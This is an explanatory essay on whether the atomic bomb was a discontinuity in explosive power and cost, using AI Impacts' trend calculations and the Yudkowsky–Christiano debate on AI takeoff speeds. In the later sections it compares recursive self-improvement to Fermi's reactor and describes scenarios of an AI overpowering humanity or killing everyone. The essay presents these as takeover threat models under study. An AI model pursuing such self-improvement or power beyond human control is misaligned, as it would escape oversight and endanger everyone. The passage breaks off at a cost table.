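# Was the atomic bomb a discontinuity, and what does it imply for sudden jumps in AI?

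## The atomic bomb, the project that built it, and the question about AI

An atomic bomb is a weapon that gets its explosive energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War, tested one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and dropped two on Japan the following month. The bomb is now a common example in arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will become powerful gradually or in a sudden jump. It seems as clear a case of a jump as any technology offers, because no single bomb before it could destroy a city. Measurement may or may not confirm that impression, and even if it does, whether it implies anything about AI is a separate question.

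### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission begins when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it into two smaller ones. The split releases energy and a few loose neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If more than one of them does so on average, the number of fissions grows with each generation in a chain reaction. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this number must grow from a single fission by more than 20 orders of magnitude before a useful share of the nuclei has split. If it doubles with each generation, this takes about 67 generations. Engineers hold the reaction at a steady rate in a reactor but let it grow uncontrolled in a bomb.

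The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission by accident in December 1938. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and expected to find elements close to it in weight, but they found barium, which has only about half as many protons. Over Christmas the physicist Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that year, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out why. According to the review article *Nuclear fission* (2026), they pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that stretches until electrical repulsion overcomes its surface tension and the drop divides. Physicists had been splitting uranium without knowing it since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Italy first did so and mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements.

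The idea of a chain reaction is older than the discovery of fission. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in 1933 while crossing Russell Square in London, according to the history *The atomic bomb* (2026), and he kept it quiet because he saw its military use. He still needed a nuclear process that would release the neutrons. This missing step became easy once news of fission spread in January 1939. Ord recounts that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and J. Robert Oppenheimer in California each realized within about a week that fission might make a chain reaction possible. In April, Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Fermi and his colleagues ran the first controlled chain reaction at the University of Chicago in December 1942, in a reactor that *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*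 (2024) lists as the Chicago Pile.

### The Manhattan Project and its two bombs

The Manhattan Project was the American programme to turn this physics into a weapon. An official committee had existed since October 1939, but it had little money and poor management. Serious work began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the government gave the programme top priority. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, while far larger sites in Tennessee and Washington State produced the material for them. At its height, the project cost about 0.4% of American national income.

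Groves's team pursued two bombs at once because nobody knew which would be ready in time. One used uranium-235, a light form of uranium that makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it was extremely laborious. Once the engineers had enough of it, the bomb, known as a gun-type bomb, was fairly simple. A conventional explosive fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, combining two pieces that were each too small to sustain a chain reaction into a mass that was large enough.

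The other bomb used plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium and chemists can separate much more easily, but the bomb itself was harder to design. Reactor plutonium contains traces of a heavier isotope, plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early. A gun-type weapon would therefore fizzle before its two pieces had fully come together. The designers at Los Alamos instead surrounded a ball of plutonium with shaped explosive charges that crushed it inwards from all sides at once. This method, called implosion, was the hardest design problem in the whole programme.

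The implosion bomb was also the one they felt they had to test, and they did so in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Scientists state the energy of such explosions as a TNT equivalent, the mass of the chemical explosive TNT that would release the same energy, and a kiloton is 1,000 tons of it. Forecasts before Trinity ranged from under one kiloton to 45, according to *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022), and some of the scientists wondered whether the device would go off at all. The official figure was 18.6 kilotons at first and 21 from 1963. In 2021 a Los Alamos team led by the chemist Susan Hanson reanalysed sand that the blast had melted into glass and estimated 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2.

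On 6 August 1945 an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, where it exploded with a force of about 15 kilotons. On 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, with a force of about 21 kilotons. The Nagasaki figure is more certain. *Bomb Parameters*, by Kerr, Young and colleagues, explains that exact duplicates of the Nagasaki bomb were exploded at Trinity and in two tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and chemists could analyse their debris. Nobody ever detonated a second bomb of the Hiroshima design, and the film that should have recorded the growth of the Hiroshima fireball was ruined in development. Estimates for Hiroshima therefore vary. Ord uses about 13 kilotons, a 1986 reassessment of the survivors' radiation doses settled on 15, and Kerr and colleagues prefer 16, plus or minus 2. These differences don't affect any comparison with chemical explosives, because the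 gap between chemical and atomic bombs is so much larger.

By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months. Nagasaki's death toll was about 60% of Hiroshima's. The bomb was ready for use six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

### How to measure a jump

Some fields always move fast, so taking only six and a half years does not by itself make the bomb a jump. By a jump, people usually mean that a technology broke away from its own past. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from extending the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

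The group's own example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the best machine of some kind scored 600 units five years ago, and the record had been rising by 2 units a year. Now somebody builds one that scores 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old pace would have taken 100 years. Five years have actually gone by, so the new machine is 95 years ahead of its time:

size of the discontinuity = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed = (200 ÷ 2) − 5 = 95 years

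AI Impacts ignores jumps of under 10 years, calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate, and calls those of at least 100 years large. The example falls just short of large. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if the old trend was regular enough for the new point to stand clearly outside it, which the researchers judge without a formula. A large robust discontinuity is thus a jump of at least 100 years from a trend that people could reasonably have relied on.

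Measuring jumps in years of progress lets us compare fields as different as bridges and explosives. But it also makes the size of a jump depend as much on how slow progress was before as on how good the new thing is, which matters for the bomb. If the record in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would have been ten years' worth of progress in five, and a five-year lead is too small to be worth recording. In a field that has barely moved for centuries, a modest improvement can count as an enormous jump.

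The size of a discontinuity also depends on the shape of the old trend. Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so their progress is best measured in doublings. Suppose a measure has doubled every ten years, last stood at 600, and then rises about a thousandfold in five years. That is about ten doublings, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the measure is again 95 years ahead of the trend. If someone instead drew a straight line through only the last decade, when the measure rose from 300 to 600, the trend would be 30 units a year and the same rise would count as about 20,000 years of progress. Both calculations are correct, but they extrapolate the past differently, so a figure for a discontinuity means little unless the reader knows which trend it is based on.

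### Takeoff, and why anyone looks to history

In writing on AI, "takeoff" means the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. Nearly everyone who uses the word expects the change to be large, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before it.

On the sudden-takeoff view, AI will cross some threshold after which its power rises abruptly, without years beforehand in which slightly weaker systems transform the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, is the best-known defender of this view. On the gradual-takeoff view, very powerful AI will arrive in a world that somewhat less powerful AI has already transformed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued for this view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds".

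Christiano also proposed a test, which Yudkowsky quoted and attacked in their written debate of 2021. Christiano counts takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached, and doubling in one year would take 100%.

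The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling begins, because any four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling as well. Four years of 20% growth followed by a year of 100% growth would count as a slow takeoff, but a jump straight from 3% to 100% would not. A takeoff that met this definition could still transform the world within a decade, so "gradual" is a better word for it than "slow".

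Yudkowsky thinks the test will fail, and also that economic growth is the wrong thing to measure. In the outcome he considers most likely, growth "stays at 5%/year" until an AI kills everyone, so economic statistics give no warning. Who is right affects how people can prepare. If the change is gradual, people will see it coming, they can try out safety methods on weaker systems, and governments have at least a chance to respond. If it is sudden, the methods have to be ready beforehand, developed without trial and error on anything comparable, and a great deal depends on who happens to build the first such system.

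Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so both camps argue from past events. AI Impacts gives two reasons for studying past technologies. First, the frequency of their jumps can serve as a base rate, a starting estimate for AI that is then adjusted for what is known about AI in particular. Second, if someone argues that AI will leap because of some feature it has, past cases can be used to check whether technologies with that feature leapt before. The bomb is of little use for the first purpose, because a single case that is famous for being abrupt cannot show how common abruptness is. It is better suited to the second, because its history is unusually well documented. Ord also points out that all five major powers of the war attempted a bomb, so one can see which obstacles stopped the others.

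Ord offers the history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and lists the obvious differences from AI: the bomb was a weapon from the start, it grew out of a total war, and governments ran the projects, whereas companies may well lead in AI. Analogies like this also carry a more general risk, which the essay on the two men's debate calls "reference class tennis". One side says that AI is an invention like the computer, which took decades to become useful, the other replies that it is an invention like the nuclear bomb, and they can continue until they run out of analogies. The only way to get past this is to ask exactly what was abrupt about the bomb, and why.

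### Abrupt by what measure?

Whether the atomic bomb was a discontinuity depends on which quantity is measured. A discontinuity is defined relative to a trend in some quantity, and the bomb had several quantities worth tracking, each with its own past trend.

One measure of the bomb is explosive power per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb about seven thousand years ahead of the previous trend on this measure. Another is the cost per ton of TNT equivalent. AI Impacts doubts that the first bombs were any improvement here, though it describes its evidence as weak. A third is strategic effect, meaning what the bomb allowed a state to do to its rivals or make them do. This has no agreed unit or trend line, and the evidence for it is the record of what the United States managed to get from being the only nuclear power until the Soviet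 Union tested a bomb in 1949.

We should not choose which measure to apply to AI by how striking its number is, because theories of smooth technological progress do not predict smoothness in everything. AI Impacts notes that some of them predict it much more strongly for cost-effectiveness than for power per kilogram. Christiano likewise expects steady progress in whatever people are working hard to improve, but allows that other features may change very quickly. His test concerns total economic output, so the cost of explosives is the closer parallel to it. Yudkowsky fears an AI that can overpower everyone else while the economy still looks normal. The closest parallel to that in the bomb's history is the third measure, particularly whether the American lead ever amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals.

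## The jump in explosive power per kilogram

In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Katja Grace (2015) used tree stumps to show how far the atomic bomb exceeded earlier explosives. For every stump that gunpowder could clear in the year 800, the same weight of 1930s explosives could clear more than three, and the same weight of the first nuclear weapons could have cleared about nine thousand.

The relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of a given explosive. TNT has a factor of 1 by definition. Black powder, the old form of gunpowder, has a factor of about 0.55, so it takes nearly two kilograms of black powder to match one kilogram of TNT.

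### How AI Impacts reached seven thousand years

AI Impacts took its factors from a table on Wikipedia and its dates from an online history of explosives. The result depends on only three values: 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800, 1.85 for hexanitrobenzene in 1942, and 4,500 for the Nagasaki bomb (Fat Man) in 1945. The researchers left out many improvements between 800 and 1942, after checking that nothing before Fat Man had a higher factor than hexanitrobenzene.

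They could afford to leave them out because of how they calculate trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they take the average growth between the first and last points of a period and do not fit a line through all the points. When the shape of a trend is unclear they lean towards treating it as exponential, which means growth by a constant percentage each year. They did so here, and the calculation then goes as follows:

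1.85 ÷ 0.5 = 3.7, which is 1.89 doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years

4,500 ÷ 1.85 = 2,432, which is 11.25 doublings in a single step

11.25 × 605 years − 3 years elapsed ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000 years. Grace's essay gave 6,000, and rounding hexanitrobenzene's value up to 2 and the period down to 1,100 years gives a number close to that. The old trend amounts to growth of about 0.115% a year, or 8% over a seventy-year lifetime.

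The value for Fat Man is about right. In December 2020, Wikipedia's *TNT equivalent* listed the bomb at 20 kilotons and 4,600 kilograms. Those figures give a factor of about 4,350, although the table lists 4,500. The more usual yield of 21 kilotons gives about 4,570. These differences hardly affect the size of the jump, because even doubling the bomb's factor would add only 605 years. If Fat Man released 24.8 kilotons, the 2021 Los Alamos estimate for its duplicate at Trinity, the jump grows by about 160 years.

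The chemical values are less certain than the nuclear ones, and they matter more because they set the growth rate. Wikipedia's editors describe their table as an example, not a precise source, and say no explosive really has a single factor. One explosive may produce twice the shock wave of another but cut one metal four times as well and a different metal seven times as well. The chemical and nuclear factors also measure different things, since the chemical ones describe demolition work and the nuclear ones are energy divided by weight. Even the energy of TNT is partly a convention. Scientists fix it at 4,184 joules per gram, but published safety figures for a real explosion range from 2,673 to 6,702. Using the highest figure would reduce the jump by about 400 years.

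### Changing the trend

Each row below changes one part of the calculation and leaves the rest as AI Impacts had it.

| Change | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| None | 6,800 years |
| Gunpowder at 0.55, as in Wikipedia's table, and not 0.5 | 7,300 years |
| RDX, a common wartime explosive with a factor of 1.60, in place of hexanitrobenzene | 7,800 years |
| The Hiroshima bomb, with a factor of about 3,400, in place of Fat Man | 6,600 years |
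| Trend starts with nitroglycerin (1.54 in 1847), not gunpowder | 4,000 years |
| Straight-line trend in place of an exponential one | 3.8 million years |

AI Impacts reports the last two alternatives together, saying that a linear trend, or an exponential one without gunpowder, still gives a jump of over three thousand years. That is true of both but misleading about the linear trend, which rises from 0.5 to 1.85 at about 0.0012 a year. At that pace, explosives would have needed millions of years to reach 4,500. Only dropping gunpowder makes the jump smaller. Starting from nitroglycerin instead is a judgment call, but it is the natural choice because nitroglycerin is far stronger than gunpowder and almost a century older than the bomb.

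The table also shows that "seven thousand years" is more precise than the history justifies, because it assumes that explosives improved by a steady 0.115% a year. Progress was uneven, and no period matched that average. Gunpowder had no serious rival for about a thousand years, then nineteenth-century chemists nearly tripled the record with nitroglycerin, and the next 95 years added only another fifth.

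Another test doesn't require choosing a trend. AI Impacts counts a jump as large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fat Man would fall short of that only if explosive power per kilogram had been doubling about every nine years before the war. In the 95 years after nitroglycerin, it rose by roughly a quarter of one doubling. No reasonable trend line through the chemical explosives comes close to the bomb, so AI Impacts had good grounds for calling the jump robust, even though its data are sparse and the exact number of years is uncertain.

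### Whole bombs and bare explosive

The calculation compares a complete nuclear bomb with chemical explosive alone. Fat Man's 4,600 kilograms included its steel casing, its fuses and a thick shell of conventional explosive, while the figure for hexanitrobenzene covers only the compound. AI Impacts acknowledges this mismatch and says it modestly understates the effect of nuclear weapons.

Comparing Fat Man with other complete bombs gives a rough idea of how much the comparison with bare explosive understates the jump. The Grand Slam, a British bomb of 1945, weighed 9,900 kilograms and had the energy of 6.5 tons of TNT, or 0.66 times the energy of TNT per kilogram. Per kilogram, Fat Man was about 6,800 times as powerful as the Grand Slam, but only 2,400 times as powerful as bare hexanitrobenzene. The jump from the Grand Slam equals about 7,700 years of progress at the old growth rate. Part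 of the Grand Slam's weight was a heavy case, which it needed to bury itself in the ground before exploding. Using the BLU-82 instead, a later American bomb with 1.10 times the energy of TNT per kilogram, reduces the jump to about 7,300 years. Neither result is a proper measurement, since nobody has compiled a trend for complete bombs going back to the Middle Ages, but both jumps are larger than the one from bare explosive, as AI Impacts predicted.

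Another comparison leaves out the casings and sets the fissile material against the explosive filling of conventional bombs. Fat Man contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, so each kilogram matched about 3.4 million kilograms of TNT, and the jump becomes 12,600 years. This overstates the jump, because a ball of plutonium that size does not explode on its own and needed tons of equipment around it to work as a weapon. Comparing whole bombs is the fairest of the three methods, and its result differs from AI Impacts' by less than a thousand years.

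### After 1945

The first atomic bombs were inefficient by later standards. In *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013), the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein calls the Hiroshima bomb "very crude". His essay is about what weapon designers call the yield-to-weight ratio, which is the relative effectiveness factor in different units. This ratio rose steeply in the fifteen years after Hiroshima.

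The Mark 5, an American fission bomb, entered service in 1952. *U.S. Deployed Nuclear/Thermonuclear Weapons* (2024) lists its weight as roughly 3,100 pounds, less than a third of Fat Man's, and its yield as up to 120 kilotons. Its implosion system used 92 shaped charges to squeeze the core more efficiently. At maximum yield, it released about 85,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, nearly twenty times Fat Man's figure.

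*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts explosive power per kilogram at about 5 million times that of TNT by 1960. This matches the American B41, a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. The B41 weighed 4,850 kilograms, and its designers rated it at 25 megatons, or 25 million tons of TNT. Nobody tested it at full power, but a smaller warhead, the W56, came within a few per cent of the same ratio in a 1962 test.

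From 1945 to 1960, explosive power per kilogram rose about 1,100-fold, or ten doublings. Each doubling took eighteen months, compared with roughly six centuries for chemical explosives. At the old rate, this increase would have taken another 6,100 years, almost as long as the original jump would have taken.

This makes it hard to call the bomb just one step. AI Impacts' series stops at Fat Man, but its rules can be applied to later bombs. The researchers assume a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. The Mark 5 would be a second large discontinuity, of about 360 years, because average growth since the year 800 was only 0.8% a year even with Fat Man included. The fast trend of 1945 to 1952 would then become the baseline, and the B41 would be less than two years ahead of it. On this reading, the hydrogen bomb, despite its novelty, was not a discontinuity in power per kilogram. The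 two-year figure is only a rough guide, because it is based on just three bombs, each entered at its highest listed yield.

The change of pace does not make the first step less abrupt. Explosive power per kilogram doubled eleven times between one data point and the next, and nothing in the record of chemical explosives pointed to such a jump. Grace also considers a world in which nuclear weapons started out weak and improved gradually between the discovery of fission and 1945. Each year would still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps in other technologies also often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

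The fast trend did not last long either. One estimate puts the practical ceiling for hydrogen bombs at about 6 million times the explosive power of TNT per kilogram, and the weapons of the early 1960s had almost reached it. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, reached only about 2 million. The W88, a modern American missile warhead, has a ratio of 1.3 million because its designers accepted a lower ratio to fit several small warheads on one missile.

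### Whether the weight mattered

A bomber can carry only so much weight. A Lancaster could carry one Grand Slam, and matching Fat Man's energy would have taken about 3,200 of them. The gap in destruction was smaller, because the radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of its energy, so the area it flattens grows with the two-thirds power. One Fat Man could therefore flatten about as much area as 220 Grand Slams, provided that their blasts did not overlap. That is still an enormous advantage for a single aircraft, but about fifteen times smaller than the ratio of energies.

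Weight also matters less to a government that can send more aircraft than to the crew of a single aircraft. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people care less about explosive power per weight than about the cost of that power, "though still quite a bit". If so, the bomb's most dramatic jump was in a measure that people had not been working hardest to improve.

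Grace lists several features of the bomb that might explain the break in the trend: a new source of energy far more concentrated than any chemical one, a surge of spending, a possibility that scientists recognized only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. The gap between 1.85 and 4,500 does not by itself show how much each contributed. AI Impacts attributes the gap to the new source of energy, and Grace argues that the minimum amount of material can explain only a tiny part of it.

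## The physics behind the jump

Gunpowder, nitroglycerin and TNT release energy through chemical reactions, in which atoms form new bonds and their electrons settle into lower-energy arrangements. Fission rearranges the nucleus, where much stronger forces are at work. A molecule of TNT and an atom of uranium weigh about the same, so they can be fairly compared one to one. Exploding TNT releases about 11 electronvolts (a unit of energy) per molecule, while fission releases about 200 million per uranium atom.

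*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) uses this gap as the first half of an explanation for the bomb's jump, and some of the essay's figures show how wide the gap is.

| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Wood | Chemical | 16 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44 |
| Hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 583,529 |
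| Uranium | Fission | 80,620,000 |

Tritium holds about 4,100 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, and the essay lists nothing in between. The gap is even wider for materials usable in a bomb, because tritium releases its energy over years and the process can't be sped up. TNT holds less energy per kilogram than firewood because it has to carry its own oxygen, while wood, petrol and hydrogen burn with oxygen from the air, but TNT releases its energy faster. Grace estimates that nuclear sources typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, but uranium holds 17.5 million times as much as TNT.

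Grace suggests that the gap exists because chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force and nuclear reactions on the strong force, which holds nuclei together. This needs a small correction for fission, because electrical repulsion drives the two halves of a uranium nucleus apart. The strong force matters because it had been holding 92 positively charged protons in a space more than ten thousand times narrower than the atom.

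### Why the first bombs did not start weak

A powerful source of energy does not guarantee a large initial improvement. Grace's example is the jet-propelled car. Jets can push a car much faster than piston engines, but the first jet cars to beat the piston cars were only slightly faster, and the big gains came later. Nuclear weapons could have begun the same way, as bombs that barely matched TNT.

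Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, was in fact a very poor use of its fuel. Complete fission gives about 19 million times the energy of the same weight of TNT, if one uses the standard value for TNT on which yields in kilotons rest. Fat Man released roughly 18% of the energy in its plutonium, and the plutonium made up only 0.135% of the bomb's weight:

19.3 million × 0.176 × 0.00135 ≈ 4,600 times TNT

That is about one part in 4,200 of what the physics allowed. If the first bomb had been another 4,200 times less efficient, it would have been no better than TNT. So the energy gap explains why a huge leap was possible, but not why the first bomb wasn't much worse.

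Grace explains the jump by critical mass. Neutrons that reach the surface of a lump of uranium or plutonium escape, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. If too many escape, each fission causes on average fewer than one further fission, and the chain reaction dies out. One could try to weaken a bomb by using less fissile material, making the device smaller or containing it less well, but each of these changes lets more neutrons escape. Grace concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and done a little weapons research each year, they would have gone from having no nuclear bombs to having powerful ones, without feeble ones in between.

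Gwern Branwen objected in a comment on the essay that nuclear explosions can be almost as small as one likes. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium tends to fizzle, with a yield under a kiloton, because the chain reaction starts early and blows the device apart before much of the material has split. The Davy Crockett, an American battlefield weapon, had a yield of about 10 tons. One possible North Korean test was so weak that the seismic record could not rule out a tunnel full of ordinary explosives.

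Branwen is right about the physics. A chain reaction needs a critical mass to grow, but having one does not determine how much the reaction grows. If the number of fissions doubles in each generation, a reaction that ends ten generations early releases about a thousandth of the energy. Ending twelve generations early would have cut Fat Man's yield from 21 kilotons to about 5 tons of TNT, close to the weight of the bomb itself.

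Another commenter replied that Grace was talking about explosive power for a given weight, and by that measure the weak weapons look much less weak. The complete Davy Crockett projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was about 290 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A Fat Man that fizzled at half a kiloton would have been 109 times as powerful, which is roughly 3,500 years ahead of the old trend in explosives. The Davy Crockett also dates from the early 1960s, and designers with fifteen years of experience made it weak on purpose, so it is poor evidence of what a beginner would have built.

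The same commenter then asked whether a weak device would have been much easier to make in 1945. This matters because there would be little reason to build a weak bomb if it cost as much as a strong one. Nobody in the thread answered, but the history of Los Alamos provides a partial answer. The simpler gun-type bomb would have fizzled with reactor plutonium, so the designers took on implosion.

They had good reason, because the fizzling bomb, though easier to design, would have used as much plutonium, the project's scarcest material. Using less plutonium would not have made the job easier, since a smaller amount becomes critical only if the explosive charges squeeze it harder. Branwen similarly guessed that no weak weapon came before the Trinity test because of the scarcity of material, the military's needs, and the ease of making a full bomb once one could make any. Grace's claim therefore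 holds in a weaker form. Feeble bombs were physically possible in 1945, but nobody had a reason to use a critical mass on one.

### The leap in technology and the runaway pile

"Critical mass" also describes an event inside a single device, which people easily confuse with the jump of 1945. As workers add uranium to a pile, the early word for a reactor, very little happens until the pile reaches the critical point. After that, the reaction can grow faster than anyone could have built the pile. Grace pointed out in the earlier essay on AI and the bomb that this sudden growth has no simple connection with how nuclear weapons overtook chemical ones.

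Either kind of abruptness can occur without the other. Chemical explosives also work by chain reaction. Each burning grain of gunpowder ignites its neighbours, so a charge explodes in an instant, yet gunpowder had no serious rival for a thousand years. Conversely, Fermi's reactor in Chicago crossed the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, but it was then producing less power than a campfire, about half a watt according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

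Grace goes further, arguing that the behaviour of piles explains only a tiny part of the jump in explosive power. Physicists learned that concentrated uranium mattered only after fission was discovered in 1938, so the whole increase would have happened within less than seven years even if there were no critical mass.

This seems to conflict with the essay Grace published seven weeks later, where critical mass is half of the explanation. The two are compatible if the energy gap explains the size of the increase and critical mass explains only why it happened in one step instead of over six or seven years.

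But Grace takes the date of the discovery as given, and the threshold may have affected that too. A small lump of uranium does nothing that a person without instruments would notice. If it had burned like gunpowder, miners or alchemists might have noticed centuries before anyone had a theory of the nucleus. Progress would then have started earlier, and the leap would have been smaller.

### Fermi's reactor as a model of self-improving AI

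When Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear physics, he usually means the pile. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he argued that an AI's intelligence could leap once it passed a point comparable to criticality in a reactor. His proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself and so becomes better at making the next improvement. People also learn and build on their discoveries, but in his view they have never redesigned the brain that makes those discoveries.

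The number of neutrons in a reactor grows if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and shrinks if k is below 1. If a reactor contains N neutrons now, it will contain N × kⁿ after n generations. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes Fermi's experiment at length. Fermi had calculated that his pile would reach a k of 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. In the experiment, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

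When k is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006), so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. The table shows what happens to 1,000 neutrons in three piles that differ only in k, ignoring new neutrons from outside the chain reaction.

| Time | k = 0.9994 | k = 1 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
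| 10 minutes | 31 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 28 minutes | 0 | 1,000 | 16.4 million |

The value of k differs by about an eighth of one per cent between the first pile and the last. The experiment ran for 28 minutes, by the Department of Energy's account. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives only 4.5 minutes, which would have allowed about a fivefold increase, but a shorter run would not change what happens on either side of the threshold.

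A tenth of a second is slow for a nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain on the companion website to their 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI that the safe range was narrow. Some neutrons are delayed because they come from the decay of fission fragments, and as long as the chain reaction depends on them, an operator has time to respond. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the multiplication factor can exceed 1 by only about 0.65% before the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, can sustain the reaction alone. Each generation in a graphite pile then lasts only about a thousandth of a second. Fermi knew this and kept the factor to at most 1.0006.

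For AI, the counterpart of k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more ways to save time. The total gain goes from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so k is 0.2 and the gains shrink toward zero. If k were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

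Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a nuclear pile repeats the same reaction, while a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. An AI would have to invent something new each time, so its growth would be much less regular than that of the neutrons.

The two cases also differ in what determines k. In Fermi's pile, k depended on the bricks and the control rods, and at such low power the neutrons hardly affected it. In a self-improving AI, the improvements themselves are supposed to change k. They might raise it, if a smarter system is much better at research, or lower it, if the easy discoveries run out. An AI could therefore cross the threshold without further human changes, or start above it and fall back below. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord counts a process as recursive self-improvement whether it explodes, only multiplies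 the speed of progress or quickly fizzles out.

Even a feedback loop that explodes need not be a discontinuity in the strict sense. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that each step of such a loop would be only a little faster than the last, although the whole might look much like a discontinuity to people living through it. The neutron count in Chicago likewise doubled smoothly, though there was an abrupt change in whether it would ever stop growing.

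Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay doubted that the story settled anything. One noted that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and predicted the result in advance, whereas Yudkowsky had no mathematical model to quantify an AI takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares now likewise say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. This alarms them, because a builder who can't calculate the threshold may cross it by accident. The lack of such a model also limits the analogy, which shows that such thresholds exist in nature but gives no evidence about whether AI has one or where it lies.

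Grace mainly criticizes what people infer about AI from the bomb. The leap in explosives came from switching between two natural energy sources of very different scales, with nothing between them, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The analogy compares AI to the pile, so the leap in explosives gives no reason to expect one in AI. People may miss this if they half remember that AI resembles nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons were a staggering leap. Yudkowsky's argument about feedback still stands, but without the seven thousand years as support.

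### "One hour earlier"

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff starts from the idea that slightly weaker AI will come before very powerful AI. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky answered that this can be true without helping anyone. He said an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier". Physicists had also experimented with other nuclear systems, but these produced hardly any net power, and no "preatomic bomb" came before the atomic one.

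Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour, because a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 lead to such different results. A weaker precursor may therefore have too little effect for anyone to notice, or arrive too late for anyone to respond.

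The hour is about right for the final positions of the control rod, which Fermi's team drew out in steps during the day. The team had longer notice that the pile would work. Tests on the afternoon of 1 December showed that it was nearly ready, according to the Department of Energy, and by that evening the scientists were convinced that it would sustain a reaction once they withdrew the rods. They could interpret those tests because they knew what k meant and had calculated where it would reach 1. Someone without the theory would have seen a harmless stack of bricks. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that a precursor need not look alarming, but the people in Chicago did have a warning, which came from calculation rather than from a smaller accident.

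## What a ton of explosive power cost

Nuclear energy made the bomb light for its power, but the bomb was still expensive. Producing a kilogram of plutonium took reactors, chemical plants and thousands of workers. A government choosing between atomic and ordinary bombs would also consider how much destruction each dollar buys, and by that measure the first atomic bombs look much less like a leap.

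### AI Impacts' estimates

AI Impacts converted the prices of several explosives into 2014 dollars and divided them by energy in tons of TNT equivalent. For early atomic bombs, it gives both a marginal and an average cost. The marginal cost is what one more bomb costs once the factories exist. The average cost is total spending, including factories and development, divided by everything produced.

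| Explosive | Calculation | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
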